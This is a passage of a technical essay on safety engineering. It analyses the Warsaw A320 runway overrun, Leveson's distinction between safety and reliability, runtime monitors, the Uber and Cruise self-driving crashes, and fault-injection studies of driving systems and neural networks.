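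The pilot banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres past the start of the runway. The two legs together needed to carry only 12,600 kg of the aircraft's weight of about 58,900 kg. But they had to share that load almost equally, and the aircraft was moving so fast that its wings still held up much of the weight. The left shock absorber registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The alternative condition for the spoilers also required both sets of wheels to be turning. The wet runway may have delayed that signal too, because the tyres probably slid on the water from the beginning, and a sliding tyre is slow to start turning.

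The pilots believed that both landing gear legs were on the ground. The pilot at the controls tried the wheel brakes after the first contact and asked his colleague for help when nothing happened. They could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency. Once the left leg registered contact, the spoilers took two seconds to rise fully, and the reversers took five seconds to reach full power. The wheel brakes started working after about four seconds. By the time all three were working, about 900 metres of the 2,800-metre runway remained.

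The Main Commission does not say that it compared the software with Airbus's written specification. But it found the aircraft serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers behaved as its list of conditions implies. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied the accident, suggested a possible failure of requirements specification, meaning that the conditions themselves were unsuitable.

### Why the aircraft was so fast

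The Main Commission concluded that the crew's decisions caused the accident and that the design of the braking system affected their actions. Pilots of other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, so the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed this if the runway was long enough. Airbus's manual allowed only 15 knots, and Airbus warned against keeping the extra speed until touchdown. At 50 feet, the aircraft was flying nearly 30 knots faster than the 130 knots recommended for its weight.

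The wind had also changed direction as a storm front crossed the airport. The control tower was using delayed data and reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The cockpit instruments displayed the wind, and the pilots discussed it but did not abandon the landing, though they still could have. The manual did not give the extra runway length needed at the higher speed. Three of the four main tyres were worn, and the official description of the airport omitted the embankment.

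The training captain in the right-hand seat, who was checking the other pilot after a 90-day break from flying, died on impact. A passenger died in the fire, probably after losing consciousness. Another 51 people had serious injuries and five had minor ones.

Without the delay, the aircraft would probably have stopped on the runway. It slowed at an average of 2.1 metres per second squared once the braking devices were working. At that rate, an aircraft touching down at 170 knots over the ground needs about 1,800 metres to stop, and 2,030 metres remained at the first contact. The margin would have been small, because the devices also take a few seconds to start. At a normal landing speed, the aircraft would probably have stopped despite the delay.

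### Leveson's distinction

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, argues that engineers confuse safety with reliability. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can have either one without the other. A chemical plant can reliably produce its chemicals while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. An old railway signal used a weight to drop its arm to "stop" if the cable broke, so a breakdown delayed trains without endangering them.

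Leveson's main example of a reliable but unsafe design is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals from the leg sensors, as engineers expected. The programmers had been told that these signals would indicate a touchdown, so the software switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, because the legs and the software both met their requirements. The software needed one more requirement, to ignore the leg sensors above a height of 40 metres.

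The A320 had the opposite problem, since its software treated an aircraft on the runway as if it were still flying. More reliable software would have applied the same conditions and produced the same delay. If the left leg's switch had been stuck in the "compressed" position, the spoilers could have risen nine seconds earlier, but the same fault would have removed one of the protections against opening the reversers in flight.

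Warsaw was not purely a component interaction accident, though, because the pilots landed with a tailwind well above the limit. Leveson counts people as components, and says that operators who do not follow specified procedures are not operating reliably. The accident supports her claim that software can meet its requirements and still contribute to a disaster, but the Mars Polar Lander is better evidence that a disaster can occur when every component meets its requirements.

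### Safety as control

Leveson proposes that engineers treat safety as a control problem. They first identify the hazards of the whole system and turn them into constraints, such as a limit on how hard a lander may hit the ground. They then design controls to enforce the constraints, which can be physical barriers, software, operating procedures, management or government regulation. An accident occurs when the controls do not enforce a constraint, whether or not a component has failed. She calls this the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP).

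In this model, a controller needs an accurate picture of the process it controls. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson wrote that an inaccurate picture is the most common reason controllers act unsafely. The controller may be a pilot who does not realise that the aircraft has stalled, or a program that responds to a stall that is not happening. At Warsaw, both the software and the pilots had a wrong picture. The software treated the aircraft as airborne, while the pilots thought it was firmly on the ground.

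Constraints can conflict, as in Leveson's example of train doors, which must stay closed unless the train has stopped at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. An A320's spoilers must stay down in flight but rise promptly after landing. The conditions in the software enforced the first constraint at the expense of the second. The Main Commission asked Airbus to consider an emergency override, which would have given the second more weight. It also made recommendations that did not concern the software, asking for better information on landing distances in the manual, better weather reports and a published description of the embankment.

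Leveson makes a stronger claim about software in general. She wrote in Communications of the ACM that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she had seen in 40 years involved a faulty implementation of "correct, complete, and safe requirements". She cites some supporting evidence from a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors arose mostly from wrong requirements and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. However, engineers found these errors during integration and system testing, and programmers may have removed many simple coding mistakes before then.

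The claim is also hard to refute. The Therac-25's software skipped a safety check whenever a counter returned to zero. This looks like an ordinary coding mistake, but one could reply that complete requirements would have ruled it out. Leveson considers requirements complete only if they distinguish the desired behaviour from that of any undesired program, and almost no real project can meet that standard. If every bug can count as a missing requirement, it is not surprising to find no accidents caused by bugs alone.

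### Whether the braking system failed

Avižienis and colleagues can answer the claim that accidents can happen without a failure, because they judge a service by the system's function as well as its specification. The braking system's function is to slow the aircraft after it lands, and for nine seconds it did not, so it failed. The fault was in the specification, and the error was the software's incorrect state, "in flight". The aircraft had completed 6,721 flights, so the fault could have been dormant for years until an unusual landing activated it. Or it may have caused short delays on earlier landings that nobody noticed because there was plenty of runway left.

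Under this reply, the chain from fault to failure still holds, but safety and reliability remain distinct. Avižienis and colleagues list them as separate attributes, defining reliability as the continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences. They and Leveson disagree mainly about the word "failure". Even under the broader definition, it is unclear whether her polluting chemical plant has failed, because it still makes chemicals, which is its function. To call the pollution a failure, one would have to include clean air in the plant's function, which is close to Leveson's idea of a constraint.

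Leveson's side replies that if a system can fail while following its specification, engineers may learn of the failure only after the damage. Avižienis and colleagues concede this. They list unwarranted assumptions among the faults a specification can contain, but it is easier to call an assumption unwarranted after an accident.

The rejoinder is right about what engineers can test in advance, but a specification can be flawed before anyone discovers the flaw. Constraints have a similar weakness. An engineer who overlooked the need for the spoilers to rise quickly after a one-sided landing when writing the specification could also overlook it when listing constraints. Leveson's method has the advantage of starting from the possible losses, so engineers are more likely to ask what happens if the spoilers rise too late.

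### What a monitor could have detected

A conformance monitor compares a system's behaviour with its specification. If one had checked the A320's spoilers against the conditions in the software, it would have raised no alarm during the nine seconds, because the spoilers were down and the conditions for raising them did not hold. Its developer could claim that it had missed nothing, but under the definition of failure used by Avižienis and colleagues, it would have missed a failure that contributed to two deaths. In Communications of the ACM, Leveson notes that testing can show only whether software is consistent with its requirements, not whether the requirements are flawed. The same applies to a conformance monitor, which in effect continues the test during operation.

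The specification also has to be clear enough to check. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the crew manual's description of the brakes into a formal notation, which helped to identify ambiguities and gaps. Even the accident report is inconsistent about the wheel brakes. The Main Commission links them to a wheel speed of 72 knots in its account of the flight, but says in its technical description that this condition does not apply to them. A programmer could not write a monitor for the brakes without finding out which account is correct.

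A monitor could instead have checked whether the aircraft was still able to stop. The deceleration it needs is v²/2d, where v is its speed over the ground and d is the remaining runway. The flight recorder's data give these values:

| Seconds after first contact | Ground speed (knots) | Runway left (metres) | Deceleration needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 2,030 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 164 | 1,690 | 2.1 |
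| 6 | 160 | 1,520 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 154 | 1,275 | 2.5 |

The monitor would need an estimate of how well the aircraft could brake, which depends on the water on the runway. The manual's distances for a wet runway with a 10-knot tailwind imply a value of about 2.2, and those for 6 millimetres of water imply about 1.6, both without reverse thrust. A monitor set to 2.2 would have raised an alarm about six seconds after the first contact, when it was probably too late. One set to 1.6 would have raised an alarm by the first contact, but also on many landings that would have ended safely. Abandoning a landing is also risky. Leveson describes near misses in which aircraft that did so came too close to others taking off from a crossing runway.

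A conformance monitor could also have made a simpler check, comparing the tailwind with the 10-knot limit, and warned the pilots before landing, while they could still climb away. This would have worked because the limit concerned the conditions of the landing as a whole. A conformance monitor is therefore most useful when its specification includes constraints on the whole system as well as rules for individual components. This is harder to arrange for learned models, which usually have no complete specification.

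### Hazards without faults in road vehicles

The car industry has separate standards for the two kinds of problem. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or limits on what the technology can do, called performance insufficiencies. An insufficiency becomes hazardous when a triggering condition activates it. For example, if a camera works as designed but cannot detect a pedestrian against low sun, it has a performance insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition.

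In these terms, the A320's rules for raising the spoilers were an insufficiency of specification, and the fast, one-sided landing was the trigger. An engineer can record this without deciding whether the braking system "failed". ISO 21448 also addresses the problem of hindsight by dividing driving scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones through analysis and testing before release. They also have to keep watching for new ones once the cars are on the road, because they can't show that they have found them all.

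ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI components. For example, a neural network could miss a cyclist because its training did not prepare it for dusk, because a programmer scaled the camera image wrongly, or because radiation flipped a bit in the chip. The car may respond the same way in all three cases, but a memory check would find only the flipped bit, and checking the code against its specification could find only the programmer's mistake.

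## Two self-driving car accidents, Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

A self-driving car can hit someone its sensors have already detected. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, 5.6 seconds after its radar first detected her. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over.

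Uber's software detected an object but did too little in response. Cruise's software responded to the collision with a manoeuvre suited to a different kind of collision.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the Tempe crash from data that Uber supplied. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and drove the car on mapped routes at up to 45 mph. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at 9:58 p.m., where there was no crosswalk.

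The software detected each object and tracked its position, labelled it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted where it would go. The prediction combined the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history, with a goal that the software assigned based on the label. For instance, the software normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's label changed, the software predicted its path without using its tracking history.

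| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Error: wrong label at the first radar detection |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Errors: wrong label and path, no tracking history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Errors: wrong label and path, history lost |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Errors: wrong label and path |
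| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Errors: wrong labels and paths, history lost at each switch |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Errors: wrong label and path, history lost |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | Errors: wrong label and path |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Errors: wrong label and path, history lost; the software plans to steer around her |
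| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Wrong label, but the software registers an emergency; design choice: no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Design choice: an alert and a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | | | Harm: impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The wrong labels and paths were errors inside the software. The failure was that the car kept going at about 44 mph towards Herzberg as she crossed the road. It is hard to say exactly when this failure began, because that depends on when the car should have slowed down. Herzberg entered the lane next to the car 3.9 seconds before impact, and a careful driver might have started braking then. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests the car needed to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking,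 so the failure had begun by then at the latest.

### Right position, wrong path

A wrong label need not be dangerous. "Bicycle" was a reasonable label for a woman pushing a bicycle, and the software kept tracking her position until the crash. Whatever her label, it could have used her earlier positions to predict that she would keep walking across the road. But Uber had designed it to ignore those positions each time the label changed, so errors in labelling caused errors in her predicted path. These lasted about four seconds, which was too long at the car's speed.

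Even with a correct label, the software might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and it could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it continuously labelled them as a pedestrian. This was a gap in the design, not a bug, and Uber had plenty of opportunity to notice it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and it trained operators to look out for them.

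The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a monitor that checked only whether the components were working would have raised no alarm. But the repeated label changes were visible inside the software from 5.2 seconds before impact, and a monitor could have used them as a sign that the predictions were unreliable. How practical such a monitor would have been depends on how often labels changed on uneventful drives.

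After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when relabelling it and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber then simulated the crash with newer software. It reported that the software labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to prevent the crash. This was Uber's own simulation of an accident its engineers had already studied, so it shows that they had fixed this problem but gives little evidence about others.

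### Why the software did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 metres per second cubed. When the software registered an emergency in Tempe, the car was travelling at 43 mph about 22 metres from the point of impact. To stop in time, it needed a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared (v²/2d).

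In an emergency, the software delayed its planned braking for one second, a pause called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that Uber expected the operator to take over if a collision was imminent. But the software did not alert her when the pause began.

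After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. But an emergency, by definition, needed more braking than the limits allowed. A second later, the car would be closer and would need even more, unless the obstacle had moved away or had never been there. So if someone was in the car's path and stayed there, the software would not brake hard and would rely on the operator to do so.

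Even if the software had skipped the pause and started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, its jerk limit would have kept the car from reaching its full deceleration before it hit Herzberg. With the software's other limits unchanged, a rough calculation that ignores any delay in the brakes gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit, the same calculation gives a little over 20 mph, a speed at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

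Uber's worry about needless braking was reasonable. Its self-driving test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not attribute these collisions to needless braking.

In August 2024, Cruise recalled the driving software in 1,194 vehicles for this kind of problem (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2024). Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* separates the problem inside the software from the resulting behaviour, which was unexpected braking that could cause a rear-end collision. Inside the software, either the sensors had become less precise because another road user was following closely, or the system responded wrongly to a perceived risk ahead.

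A one-second pause filters out errors that disappear within a second, but it also delays braking by a second in every real emergency, and at 43 mph a car covers about 19 metres in that time. Uber could have had the car brake moderately during the pause. A false alarm would then have caused a milder and less risky slowdown, and in a real emergency the car would already have been losing speed. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development. It criticised Uber for combining the pause with a rule against braking to soften an unavoidable crash, and for having too few other safeguards.

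Uber phased out the pause after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and had changed other parts of the software, so this doesn't show that the pause was unnecessary at 45 mph on busier roads.

### The safeguards that were missing

The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

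Volvo's system was in effect a runtime monitor for dangerous situations. It ran independently of Uber's software, so it would not have used that software's wrong labels and paths. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 of the variations, partly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

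These results may be too favourable, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system could also respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was travelling. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-created the crash on a test track with a dummy and a standard XC90, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the accident, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority, so the technical obstacles could be overcome.

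The operator was the remaining safeguard. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight and safeguards against inattention as contributing causes. The other contributing causes it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

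Research cited by the NTSB shows that people monitor automated systems poorly and are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The Therac-25's operators ignored alarms because there were so many, whereas Uber's operator had little to do on most drives and stopped watching. Uber had made this more likely about five months earlier, when it cut the crew from two people to one. Its cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings.

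An alert might have helped if it had come much earlier. The operator needed about a second to act after she looked up, so an alert at the start of the one-second pause would probably have come too late for her to stop. Volvo's warning, 2.5 seconds before impact, would have given her a better chance.

### How the Cruise taxi hit the pedestrian

Cruise (2024) published an investigation of the San Francisco accident by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and General Motors. It includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford Law School, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Exponent's criticisms of the software are therefore more convincing than its conclusion that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, although its timings do support that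 conclusion.

The pedestrian was crossing against a red light when a human-driven Nissan hit her in the lane next to Cruise's self-driving taxi. Until then, Cruise's software had tracked her consistently and labelled her correctly. It had predicted her path and the Nissan's to check whether either would conflict with the taxi's, but it did not check whether the two might collide with each other. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. Because brakes take time to respond, the software would have had to request braking at that moment to avoid her. The taxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

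The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the contact. It then moved forwards with the pedestrian underneath, reaching 7.7 mph, and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after first hitting her. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes how the software was supposed to respond to a collision. A collision detection subsystem chose between two fallbacks, stopping where the car was or pulling over out of traffic, based on which road users were involved, where on the car the impact had occurred, and how severe it seemed. After a light scrape along the side of the car, for example, pulling over may protect the passengers and let other traffic pass.

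In San Francisco, the subsystem detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. Exponent traces this to inaccurate tracking of the pedestrian's position. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but did not label or track them. It therefore started a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane, instead of making an emergency stop and staying there.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so this manoeuvre should not have required it to move. But the software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop. Exponent calls the misclassified collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. A correct map would probably have masked the first error, because the car would have had no reason to pull forward.

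Labels made no difference in San Francisco, although they had been important in Tempe. Cruise's software labelled the pedestrian only intermittently around the time of the collision, but it treated everything other than vehicles the same way when choosing its response. A monitor for wrong labels could have detected errors in both accidents, but correcting them would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco.

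A monitor of wheel movement finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's leg was against the left rear wheel, which began to turn differently from the other three. The accumulated difference put the car into a "degraded state" 5.8 seconds after the first contact, and this triggered an immediate stop. The monitor was not designed to detect a person under the car, so it limited the harm only because her body had affected a wheel, and only after the car had started dragging her.

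The harm that this fallback did was easy to miss at first. Early on 3 October, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, because they did not yet know that it had moved again. The 14-second video then available showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, but not the dragging. Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by that morning, but they did not explain it in their first meetings with regulators. According to Quinn Emanuel, they intended the regulators to learn of it from a longer video, but connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars three weeks later. The lesson for evaluating a monitor is to keep recording after the alarm, because otherwise harm done by the fallback may appear to come from the original event.

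### How rare the problem was

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this subsystem once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total. At that rate, one would expect between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions, so it is not surprising that driving on the road had not exposed the problem earlier. Cruise based its estimate on past driving data and simulations run after the accident.

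The recall covered 950 driving systems. Cruise updated the subsystem and said the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The update addressed only what a car does after a collision. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was investigating more broadly whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

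### Choosing a fallback when the diagnosis may be wrong

In Tempe, the software measured Herzberg's position but did not correctly predict her path, and when it finally detected the danger, its rules suppressed braking. More sensitive object detection would have helped little, but better path prediction or an independent system with permission to brake could have saved her.

In San Francisco, the software did act, but it made matters worse. As with Ariane 5's shutdown on an exception, the designers had planned the response for a different event. A fair test of the collision detector would check whether it noticed the collision, whether it identified the type of collision correctly, and whether the car ended up in a safer state. A test that checked only whether it noticed collisions would count this accident as a success.

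Even a good detector will sometimes misclassify a collision, so the choice of fallback should allow for doubt. Let p be the probability that a person is under the car or against it, D the harm from dragging them, and B the harm from blocking a lane. Pulling over is then the better choice only if

p × D < B

Suppose, for illustration, that dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a city lane for a while. The car should pull over only if the chance that its movement would endanger somebody is below 1 in 1,000. The chance was far higher than that, because Cruise's software had been tracking a pedestrian a few metres away moments earlier and no longer had an accurate position for her. A simple rule that the car should not move after a collision if a pedestrian who was close by is unaccounted for would have been enough. On a motorway, blocking a lane is much worse, and staying put could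 be the more dangerous choice.

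## Fault injection in self-driving software and neural networks

Accident investigators study errors that ended in harm, so they rarely learn what share of similar errors caused no harm. Engineers estimate that share with fault injection. They deliberately corrupt a value, let the system run and compare the result with a golden run, an identical run without the corruption. The error may disappear, crash the program, change the output or lead to a hazard. Voas and Miller did this on a small scale in their propagation trials.

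The experimenter has to choose a fault model, which specifies which values to corrupt, when, and by how much. A common one is the bit flip, in which one of the zeros and ones that make up a number changes to its opposite. Radiation can cause a soft error, in which a bit flips but the chip isn't damaged. Worn or badly made chips can produce wrong values repeatedly.

### Corrupting two driving systems

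Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a tool called DriveFI and used it on two complete driving systems. These were DriveAV, which belongs to the chip maker NVIDIA, and Apollo 3.0, open-source software from the Chinese company Baidu. Both ran in simulators, DriveAV in three motorway scenarios and Apollo in three urban ones. The researchers used three fault models:

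- They flipped random bits in the results of instructions on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the neural networks. They did this only with DriveAV.
- They overwrote the outputs of software modules in both systems, for instance by setting the throttle to its maximum or making an obstacle disappear. The corruption lasted for one scene, meaning one camera frame, or for 10 to 100 scenes in a row.
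- They overwrote single outputs in Apollo at moments that a statistical model had picked out as dangerous.

Jha and colleagues call all of these "faults", but in Avižienis and colleagues' terms, overwriting a module's output creates an error directly and skips the stage at which a fault might stay dormant. Such corruption should therefore reach the brakes and steering more often than a bit flip deep in the GPU.

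In 2,400 runs with GPU bit flips, 1.9 per cent of the flips corrupted the commands to the throttle, brakes or steering, and 7.35 per cent made the software crash or hang. None led to a hazard. Jha and colleagues expect backup computers to take over after a software crash, but they did not test this. A backup is more likely to help here than on Ariane 5, because a random bit flip affects only one computer.

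Corrupting a single module output at a random moment caused no hazards either. New sensor data arrived 7.5 times a second, so the software soon replaced a wrong value. It also combined data from several sensors and smoothed its commands to the car. If the car had already sped up, it could still brake. DriveAV braked after its throttle command had been corrupted for 30 consecutive scenes, or about four seconds. In a similar run, Apollo didn't have enough time to stop.

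About 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazard. A few hazards occurred when the researchers held one output at a fixed wrong value for many scenes. But they considered single faults more likely in practice, and wanted to know when one would be enough to cause a hazard.

### Choosing faults with a Bayesian network

To define danger, Jha and colleagues used the safety potential, δ:

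δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop at its maximum comfortable deceleration. The car is safe while δ is positive both lengthways and sideways. Lane edges count as obstacles.

In one of their examples, a car travelling at 33.5 metres per second is accelerating when another car moves into its lane, which cuts δ from 20 metres to 2. If an error then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, δ becomes negative and braking can no longer prevent a crash. If the car brakes at, say, 5 metres per second squared, gaining just 0.3 metres per second adds 2 metres to its stopping distance. A few seconds earlier, the same error would have used up only part of the 20-metre margin.

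Each Apollo scenario had 2,400 scenes, and there were 41 types of single fault, which makes 98,400 possible injections. At nine minutes per simulation, trying them all would have taken 615 days for one scenario. The researchers therefore used a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by arrows from cause to effect and gives the probability of each variable's values given its causes. They proceeded as follows:

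1. They arranged the arrows to match the flow of data through the driving software over three successive time steps, and trained the network on simulated runs with and without random faults.
2. They ran each scenario without faults and recorded the variables in every scene.
3. For each scene and type of fault, they set the corrupted variable to its wrong value in the network. They also cut the arrows leading into it, because its usual causes no longer determined it.
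4. From the network's prediction of the car's most likely speed and direction one step later, they calculated the new stopping distance.
5. If δ had been positive and was now zero or negative, they classed the fault as critical and tried it in the simulator.

This search found 561 critical faults in less than four hours, and simulating them took about another 54 hours. In the simulator, 460 of them, or 82 per cent, led to a hazard, meaning that the car came within a metre of an obstacle in its path or strayed at least 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. Accidents involving a pedestrian made up 95 per cent of these hazards.

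Jha and colleagues calculate that their method was 3,690 times as fast as trying every fault, not counting the 54 hours of simulation. With those hours included, it was at least 250 times as fast.

The Bayesian search found 460 hazards and random injection found none, but the comparison is less clear-cut because nearly half of the random injections were GPU bit flips in DriveAV, while the Bayesian search covered only module outputs in Apollo. The 460 hazards are about 1 in 640 of the 295,200 possible faults in the three Apollo scenarios. A tester drawing faults at random from that list would expect to find a hazard about every four days of simulation. The Bayesian method found one about every eight minutes.

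Nobody simulated the faults that the network classed as harmless, so it is unknown how many hazards it missed. In the scenarios, no vehicle followed the test car, and the criterion for a hazard considered only obstacles in the car's path and the car's position in its lane. An error that made the car brake sharply for no reason would therefore have counted as harmless, although unnecessary braking was the problem behind Cruise's 2024 recall.

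### Why a flipped bit often disappears

The same masking happens on a smaller scale inside a neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and passes its outputs, called activations, to the next layer. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017), Li, Hari and colleagues flipped bits in simulated chips running four image classifiers that are small by current standards.

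In the AlexNet classifier, two common operations, ReLU and max pooling, masked an average of 84 per cent of the errors before they reached the last layer. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so an error that turns −3 into −300 has no effect. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small area, which removes a wrong value if a correct neighbour is larger.

An error that reaches a network's last layer may still leave the answer unchanged, because the answer depends only on which label has the highest score. If "truck" scores 0.9 and "bus" 0.05, an error that lowers the first score to 0.8 still leaves "truck" as the answer. Only about 5.5 per cent of the errors that reached AlexNet's last layer changed the ranking. Errors that did change the top label could be serious. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that might not brake because the network labels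 a truck as a bird.

Most of the errors that change the label are very large. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, as in scientific notation but with powers of two. In a 32-bit number, flipping the lowest bit of the mantissa changes the value by about one part in ten million. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, bit 30, multiplies or divides the value by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

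Bit 30 is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, so flipping it to 1 makes a small number enormous. Flipping it from 1 to 0 shrinks a larger number to nearly zero, which usually does less damage because most values in a network are already close to zero. ReLU passes an enormous positive number through unchanged, and max pooling always selects it.

The number format and the design of the network strongly affect the results. A bit flip during AlexNet's calculations changed the top label in 0.38 per cent of cases with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and in 7.19 per cent with a fixed-point format that allowed values up to about two million, far larger than the network needed. In another test, Li and colleagues flipped bits in a memory buffer, which changed the top label in 0.16 per cent of cases for AlexNet and 69.7 per cent for ConvNet. ConvNet is shallower and has no normalisation layers, which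 bring extreme values back towards their neighbours.

Li and colleagues also designed a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when an activation falls outside its layer's normal range by more than 10 per cent. It detected 92.5 per cent of the errors that changed the label. They report a precision of about 90 per cent, but they define precision as 1 minus the share of all injected faults that were harmless and still raised an alarm. That share was therefore nearly 10 per cent. If 2 per cent of faults changed the label, for example, there would be about five false alarms for every correct one, and precision in the usual sense, the share of alarms that are justified, would be about 16 per cent.

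### Bit flips in language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so an error can spread through the text as well as through the model's layers.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the GPU's registers, which hold the numbers that instructions are working on. They tested six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 3.2 billion parameters. A single flip had no effect in 78.3 per cent of runs on average. In the other 21.7 per cent, the program crashed or at least one token changed. With eight flips, this share rose to 85.6 per cent, close to the 85.9 per cent expected if each flip acted independently (1 − 0.783⁸).

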